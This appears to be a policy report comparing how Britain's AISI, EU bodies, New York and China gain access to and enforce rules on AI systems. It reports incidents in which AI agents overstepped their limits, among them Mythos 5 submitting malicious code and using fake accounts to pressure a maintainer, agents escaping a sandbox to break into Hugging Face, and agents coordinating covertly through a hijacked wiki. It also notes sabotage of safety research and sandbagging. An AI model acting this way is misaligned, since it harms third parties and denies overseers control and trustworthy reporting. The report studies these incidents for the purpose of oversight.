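On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the company shared it with 12 large American technology firms and about 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. European governments also wanted to examine the model, but they had to ask Anthropic for access because none of them could order the company to hand it over at that point.

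### Who tested the model, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results within six days of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

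The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Two days after the results came out, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and how to respond to it.

AISI tested a newer version in May. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The second result is harder to dismiss, and AISI could obtain it only because its access continued after the first round of tests.

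On the continent, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had gained some insight into how the model works but had not been able to test it. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the European Parliament on 6 May that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not gained access to the model. She still cited "our analysis of the model", which presumably relied on published material such as AISI's results.

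The first EU body to test a Mythos model was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It began in September, five months after the announcement.

| Institution | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Mythos Preview in April, a newer version in May, Mythos 5 by June; reportedly not Mythos 5.1 before its launch | GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| BSI (Germany) | Talks in April, but no testing | OpenAI began contacting member states in May |
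| AI Office (EU) | Talks, with no access reported | OpenAI offered the Commission access in May |
| ENISA (EU) | An offer in late May, then Mythos 5 in September; not Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release |

### Staff, pay, budgets and computing power

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the government department it belongs to. The Decoder puts AISI's public funding at £100 million. To compete with AI companies, AISI can offer technical experts twice the normal civil service salary. Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that it does this by counting their pay as research and development, which falls under capital spending. A streamlined approval process also makes hiring much faster.

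Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which is probably much the same team at a different time. The AI Office therefore has about 40 people at most who are comparable to AISI's 100 technical staff.

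The AI Office has had trouble hiring. In autumn 2025 key leadership posts were vacant, pay scales left little room to attract people from industry, and recruitment was so slow that candidates took other jobs. Farrell adds that the office's technology specialists work on annually renewable contracts that can last no more than six years. The post of lead scientific adviser, first advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April. In May five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources didn't match its tasks.

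The budgets are harder to compare. AISI does its own work and also has more than £15 million for research grants, while the Commission has put out a €9 million tender for outside organisations to evaluate models.

Computing power doesn't explain the difference in access. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost no more than $10,000, which the EU could easily afford. Bigger tests would cost more, and AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But the EU never got far enough for cost to matter, and its public supercomputers were no help with a closed model.

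### The argument that skill earned Britain its access

The Decoder argues that Europe lacked an institution that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. It cites Anthropic's signing of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models as evidence that the company was willing to cooperate with the EU.

Technical skill plausibly helps a government agency get access because skilled testers can offer the developer something in return. A developer has good reasons to turn testers away, because they might leak the model, delay its launch or publish something embarrassing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how, by September 2025, AISI researchers were receiving Anthropic's models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and looking for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic then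 used their findings to improve its defences. An agency that can't do such work has to ask for access without offering this help in return.

AISI doesn't seem to have softened its findings in return for access. Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5 included an AISI finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

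But skill and access also reinforce each other. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists "priority access to top models" on its website as part of the support it gives staff. Researchers who want to study frontier models will prefer an employer that has access to them, and they get better at testing by doing it. AISI has had this advantage since 2023. It is unclear whether it got its first agreements because its staff were skilled, or attracted many of its skilled staff because it had the agreements.

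### Other explanations for the EU's wait

The EU lacked legal leverage in April. The AI Office's enforcement powers were not due to start until 2 August, and Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. However, the Act also covers some internal use, and Farrell argues that it applies from the pre-training stage if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU.

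This explains why the EU couldn't force Anthropic to cooperate, but not why Britain did better, since Britain couldn't force it either. Both were asking Anthropic to grant access voluntarily, and only Britain's AISI got it quickly.

The law may have had more effect later. In May a Commission spokesperson said that the EU would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers under the law took effect. A few weeks later, at the end of May, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Testing started about five weeks after the powers took effect. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

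ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and it got access through Anthropic's own programme, for defensive use only. The same article therefore seems generous in presenting this access as one of the first clear examples of the Act working as its drafters intended. If the Commission had used its new powers, the model would probably have gone to the AI Office.

The need to set up secure facilities caused some of the delay between the offer and the first test. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about "secure access" on the European side. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two parties also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies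 used the model.

Such caution was reasonable for a newcomer, since even AISI, the most experienced public tester in Europe, lost control of a test. In July, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that nobody came to harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. But building a secure test facility also takes technical staff, so part of this delay may come from a shortage of skill.

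The US government caused some of the delay too. About 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and ENISA's first tests, and the June order was in force for 18 of them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that after the order ended, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. AISI was still allowed to test it. The reason might be AISI's skill, its earlier agreements with Anthropic or Britain's close relations with Washington, but the Mythos case alone isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

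### OpenAI's offers to the EU

OpenAI's dealings with the same EU institutions provide a useful check. In May it offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to ensure Europe's institutions and infrastructure were properly defended (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week.

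The EU's shortage of testers therefore didn't prevent it from getting a frontier model when the developer wanted to share one. This counts against the strongest version of the argument from skill, which is that the EU had to wait for Mythos because it had nothing to offer. OpenAI did gain a chance to look more helpful than Anthropic, which was under pressure from European politicians and had just turned down an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

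The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI released Astra to the public, while Anthropic never made Mythos 5 generally available, so sharing Astra with ENISA added less risk. ENISA may also have had its security arrangements ready by September because it had already worked with GPT-5.6-Cyber. AISI got Astra before the release, when OpenAI could still change the safeguards. Technical skill may matter less for getting a model at all than for getting it early and being able to examine it in depth.

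The depth of ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 is uncertain because neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency received. AISI used a version with the safeguards turned off, and ENISA would need the same to measure the model's full hacking ability.

### How Britain lost access in September

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations got access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

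Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". By then the companies had also released Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, and AISI reportedly wouldn't get those either, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

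AISI can't have become much less skilled between June, when its findings on Mythos 5 appeared in Anthropic's report, and the start of September. Its pay and budget hadn't collapsed either. The reversal is better evidence than the original comparison with the EU, because AISI stayed roughly the same while its access changed. It shows that skill isn't enough to keep access when the developer, or the developer's government, decides against it.

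Anthropic hasn't explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. The July incident is another possible reason, because the company paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls afterwards. That might explain the decision on one model, but not a White House request that also covered OpenAI. Retaliation for bad publicity seems unlikely, since AISI had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's announcement suggests the US government was involved, as the company said it was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1.

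Authority also explains the order in which governments got access better than skill does. CAISI is much smaller than AISI, but the US government could still insist on going first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

Britain got its access back through diplomacy. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 1 December AISI published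 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it had tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled, so at least one developer was giving it deep access again.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had written in September that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The quick restoration of access makes this look too pessimistic. AISI's reputation may have helped Narayan's case, though nobody has said so publicly. But Britain needed the consent of both an American company and the American government, and could not force either to give it.

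### A legal right to test, and the EU's plan

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could, for example, require developers to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain. Such a law might not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The EU faced the same problem in April.

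Britain could pass a law giving AISI access to the model beneath any product available in Britain, including versions that the developer sells only elsewhere. This would cover Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with the generally available Fable 5.1. Anthropic would then have to comply or withdraw Fable 5.1 from Britain. If the US government forbade it to comply, it would probably withdraw, so British users would lose Fable 5.1 and AISI still wouldn't have access to the model. A right of access is most useful to a government whose market is too valuable for the developer to leave.

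The EU has a larger market than Britain and, since August, a legal right to demand access, but its cybersecurity plan relies heavily on negotiation. In July the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised a "blueprint for structured access", guidance to help European public bodies and companies get access to advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a secure platform for testing AI, due by the end of 2026. The Commission will also fund an EU evaluation capacity, which should start work in 2027 and support the AI Office. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations.

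The secure platform should help, because the lack of agreed safeguards delayed ENISA over the summer. The evaluation capacity addresses the shortage of testers, although it arrives more than a year after Mythos Preview. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate hacking abilities with its own staff, rather than depend on what developers report about themselves. Farrell advises combining Britain's approach to pay and hiring with the EU's legal powers.

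That combination would have helped the EU in April and AISI in September. The EU's powers were not yet in force, but a team like AISI's could have made it a more attractive partner for Anthropic. AISI had the team but needed a way to insist on access. The blueprint won't give anyone such a way, because it advises the organisations that want access and places no duty on the developers who can refuse it.

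## Enforcement records in New York, the EU and China

A legal right to examine AI systems has little effect until an agency uses it. New York City has been able to enforce a law on hiring software since July 2023, China has required companies to file public chatbots with the state since August 2023, and the EU's AI Office got its enforcement powers in August 2026. All three have a kind of legal authority that Britain's testers lacked in September, so their records give some idea of what else a regulator needs.

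### A bias audit for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer using such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that software will assess them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

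The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 obeys the law as long as it publishes the figure. The hope is that applicants will avoid such employers and that employers will buy fairer tools.

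The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one has to audit it, depending on how much weight their managers give the score.

New York City has authority over employers, but most of them lease their tools from software companies, many of which are based elsewhere. Neither the employer nor its auditor typically has the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two honest auditors could examine the same tool quite differently.

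### Employers that publish nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, acting as job seekers and spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The rest did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, or may send its notices by email. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that obey but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere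 but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour without an inspection.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Those clients had a motive, since the paper calculates that the penalty is at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

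The students looked within months of the law taking effect, and mostly at employers that hire Cornell graduates, but a later, broader search also found few audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

New York therefore has the same circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe for models used inside AI companies. The department needs to know how an employer uses its software before it can tell whether the law applies. Better engineers wouldn't help the department find out how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score. A duty to register the software would help more, as would routinely asking employers how they use it.

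### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The department checked audits posted by 32 companies, which it chose from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

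This is close to the comparison that the auditing experiments lacked. The city and state reviewers were all public employees working under the same law, and they seem to have read the same published documents. If the state's list is right and includes the city's one finding, the city department caught about 6% of the problems. Neither a weak law nor poor access can explain that gap. Computing power can't explain it either, since reading a posted audit doesn't require AI chips.

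The two groups differed in more than skill. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it. It had also arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had some of the expertise the department lacked. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the department acknowledged its limited technical ability but did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool was covered.

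The state's findings also required different levels of expertise. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Judging the data and methods takes some knowledge of statistics, while someone with a checklist can verify that a company has posted everything the law requires. A breakdown of the findings by type would show how much each contributed to the gap.

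The 17 violations the state auditors found are only potential ones. Nobody knows the true number among these companies, whereas the red team in AISI's sandbagging game knew which models were sandbagging. The department says it sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and auditors assessing an agency have some reason to overcount. But even if half of their findings were wrong, the city would have missed most of the real violations. The gap between the two counts is decent evidence that how a regulator examines its records can matter a great deal when law and access stay the same. It is weaker evidence about technical skill, because care, procedure and effort differed too.

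Some of the department's other failures weren't caused by a lack of machine learning expertise. It relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

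*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to examine why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the violations the state had found.

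The city has since changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. If the department now starts finding violations of Local Law 144, it will be hard to tell whether the new analysts' technical skill or the commissioner's desire to bring cases made the difference, because they arrived together.

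Connecticut has chosen rules that are easier to enforce. Its 2026 law on hiring software borrows from New York's but replaces the bias audit with written notice to applicants and employees, required from October 2027. An official can check for a notice without any statistics, but the notice does not show whether the tool is fair.

### How to read a short list of penalties

A regulator may issue few penalties because companies are complying, because it can't detect violations, or because it doesn't want to act on them. The table shows three invented cities, each with 1,000 employers covered by a law.

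| City | Employers breaking the law | Share the regulator detects | Share of detected cases it fines | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies comply | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |
| Regulator can't see | 400 | 2% | 100% | 8 |
| Regulator won't act | 400 | 80% | 2.5% | 8 |

All three cities issue eight fines, so telling them apart requires an independent estimate of one of the other columns. The Comptroller produced one for detection by having other people check the same companies, and the result suggests that New York resembles the city whose regulator can't detect violations. But the department also declined to investigate the state's findings fully, as a regulator might if it were unwilling to act or lacked the resources to.

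Nobody has run a similar check on the large majority of employers, which publish nothing. The city could pick 100 of them at random, ask how each uses hiring software, and demand documents where the answer looks doubtful. Levine's department can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale. Such a survey would show how many employers are breaking the law, which *Null Compliance* could not determine.

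### What the AI Office may demand

The EU's powers are much stronger than New York's and apply to the developer itself. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the EU's powers build on each other.

| Article of the AI Act | Power over developers of general-purpose models | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
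| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code | None |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The office can carry out an evaluation if documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the office can appoint some of them to do the evaluation. The office has also finally filled the post of lead scientific adviser, with Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. These arrangements let a small office draw on outside expertise, although Christoph doubts that many qualified evaluators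 are available.

Source code is of limited use because the code that runs a large model is fairly short, and most of what the model has learned is in its weights. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but "other technical means" might cover them. If a developer refuses access, the office may have to argue in court that the phrase covers weights before its testers can do the kind of retraining that exposed a sandbagging model in AISI's game.

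Under Article 93 the Commission can take a model off the EU market or order changes to it. It can also make a company's own promises binding and close the case, as it does in competition law. Binding promises would suit a regulator that knows what is wrong with a model but not how to fix it, because the developer has to propose the fix. The regulator still has to judge whether the fix would work. None of the four articles would help a hospital keep using a model that its developer withdraws.

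A fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million alternative applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it could be a much larger share of turnover. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas enforcement of the EU's data protection law depends on 27 national authorities, some of which critics say have too few staff. However, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

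### From dialogue to formal requests

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and wrote that they would still come first after the formal powers took effect. Those powers were for cases where the dialogues fell short.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal demands on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, under the heading "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

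Most of the requests seem to have been about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it.

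Companies have to answer the Commission's requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received none because the office had already been in close dialogue with them, so a company's absence from the list could be a good sign. However, the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which companies are absent.

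So far, the AI Office has used the power that requires the least technical skill. An official can notice a missing training-data summary without having trained a model, but checking an answer about security requires examining the developer's systems, and the office has at most about 40 comparable technical staff. A regulator short of testers would send questionnaires and put off evaluations, but a well-staffed one might do the same in its first months, since the Act provides for documents before evaluations.

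The EU's rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore weak evidence of anything. Better evidence will come when the AI Office doubts a developer's written answer. If the office then asks for the model, it probably believes it has staff who can examine the model.

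### A break-in that lawmakers read about on a blog

The July attack on Hugging Face was an early test of whether the Act gets European officials the information they need. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face's live systems. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," said Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, according to The Next Web.

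Benifei's complaint may not apply to the Commission. Euractiv links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, so the Commission could have received that notice while members of Parliament found out from the blog. Whether the notice came before the blog post matters for judging the law, because a notice that arrives after a public announcement adds detail but gives no warning.

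In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article, the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests may be the same ones as in August, because Virkkunen described their subjects in much the same way both times.

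Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it had never released. If the duty doesn't cover unreleased models, a company might have to report a serious incident involving its public chatbot but not an equally serious attack by an internal model.

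Another case shows how much such reporting depends on the company. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the company's report to the Commission. The Commission would not say when it received the report, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay". According to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything publicly.

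OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it isn't obvious that either deadline applied. But a regulator would surely want to know early that a company's agents had been exchanging messages on someone else's website for two months.

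More engineers in Brussels would not have discovered the wiki, because they had no access to OpenAI's logs, and more computing power would not have helped either. The Commission needed the company to have a clearer duty to report, and a way to learn about incidents that the company misses or does not report. The AI Office has a secure channel for whistleblowers and a complaints tool, which may reveal some of them. Given New York's experience with its helpline, someone should send a few test complaints to check that they arrive.

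### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to file some generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public. The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and companies must also assess the security of these services before launch. In practice this covers most public chatbots, so the regulator can learn about them before they launch. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

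The company does most of the testing itself or pays someone else to do it, following a 2024 technical standard that has since become a national standard. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those in the sample. To prevent developers from making a chatbot refuse everything, the standard adds questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. People also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable.

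The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes the file to Beijing. Officials also question the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that, according to an employee of one AI company, the company failed at first for reasons that were not very clear and had to ask its peers what to change. It passed on the second attempt, months later. The government got the model changed without specifying how, because the company could not launch until the model passed.

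This works because the standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and an official can recognise a forbidden political answer without understanding the model. Other categories cover discrimination, trade secrets, personal rights and the reliability of services in areas such as medicine. None of the categories requires the company to measure whether the model can break into a computer network or hide its abilities during a test, so an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face might pass.

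The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing it. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in American law. China's record is therefore good evidence that a state can control what public chatbots tell people, but it provides much less evidence about whether a state can control dangerous abilities, which take more technical skill to detect.

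Enforcement in China relies heavily on the companies through which people reach chatbots. In August 2023, shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese app store. The state can also block foreign websites, and it has a large bureaucracy that was already policing online content. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

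That is far more visible action than New York or the EU has taken, but like a short list of penalties, the figure doesn't show how many offending products the regulator missed. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of services that complete the filing but not those that fail, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is. A list of 700 approved models might reflect strict testing or a formality that nearly everyone eventually passes.

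China's shortage of computing power could in principle make control easier by limiting model training to a few companies, but the number of filings suggests that the regulator still has a lot to oversee. The regulator's power comes mostly from its ability to keep products off the Chinese market, which more chips would not increase.

China's filing system gives Beijing little control over copies of a model abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors suppress. Beijing could still order DeepSeek to change or shut down its own chatbot, but it could not change Perplexity's copy.

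## What oversight of aviation, cars and other industries shows

AI regulators have had only a few years to learn their work, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tested cars since the early 1970s and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified a Boeing 737 in 1967. Neither agency owns the factories it oversees, yet the FAA can still ground aircraft. When these agencies failed, official inquiries examined whether they had lacked power, information or understanding.

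### Nine audit regimes

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine industries handle audits: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, credit ratings, company accounts, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All the cases are American except online platforms, which fall under European rules. The paper divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and examines who does each part.

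Public bodies do more of the work themselves when a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, a company's claims are expensive to check, and the information is sensitive. They also do more when a few companies dominate the market, which leaves fewer audits to carry out. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, officials take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. There are too many kinds of device for an agency to test them all, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

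The table gives the paper's rough staffing estimates for seven of the regimes. The last column assumes that an AI regulator would need as many staff per dollar of industry revenue as the regulator in that row.

| Regime | Public staff working on audits | Share in technical jobs | Access to company information | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 70–90% | On demand | 600–900 |
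| Medical devices | 1,200 | 70–90% | On demand | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 40–60% | On demand | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 70–90% | If they suspect a problem | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0–20% | Limited | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | 70–90% | If they suspect a problem | Under 30 |

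Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States may need hundreds of public AI auditors. The scaling is crude because the nuclear estimate multiplies 40 real people by 30 to 50, and because an AI company that doubles its revenue doesn't necessarily release twice as many models. Hundreds is still plausible, since aviation and medical devices, the two regimes with the most staff, both suggest a number in that range.

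Public bodies that do their own audits can usually demand information at any time. In several industries, including aviation, regulators learned from this access, wrote more standardised guidelines, and only later let private auditors take over some of the work. This is a reason for governments to test frontier models themselves at first, even if they eventually want a private market for audits.

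The study describes who does what in each industry's oversight but doesn't measure whether that oversight works. Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, yet by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the Boeing 737 Max's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

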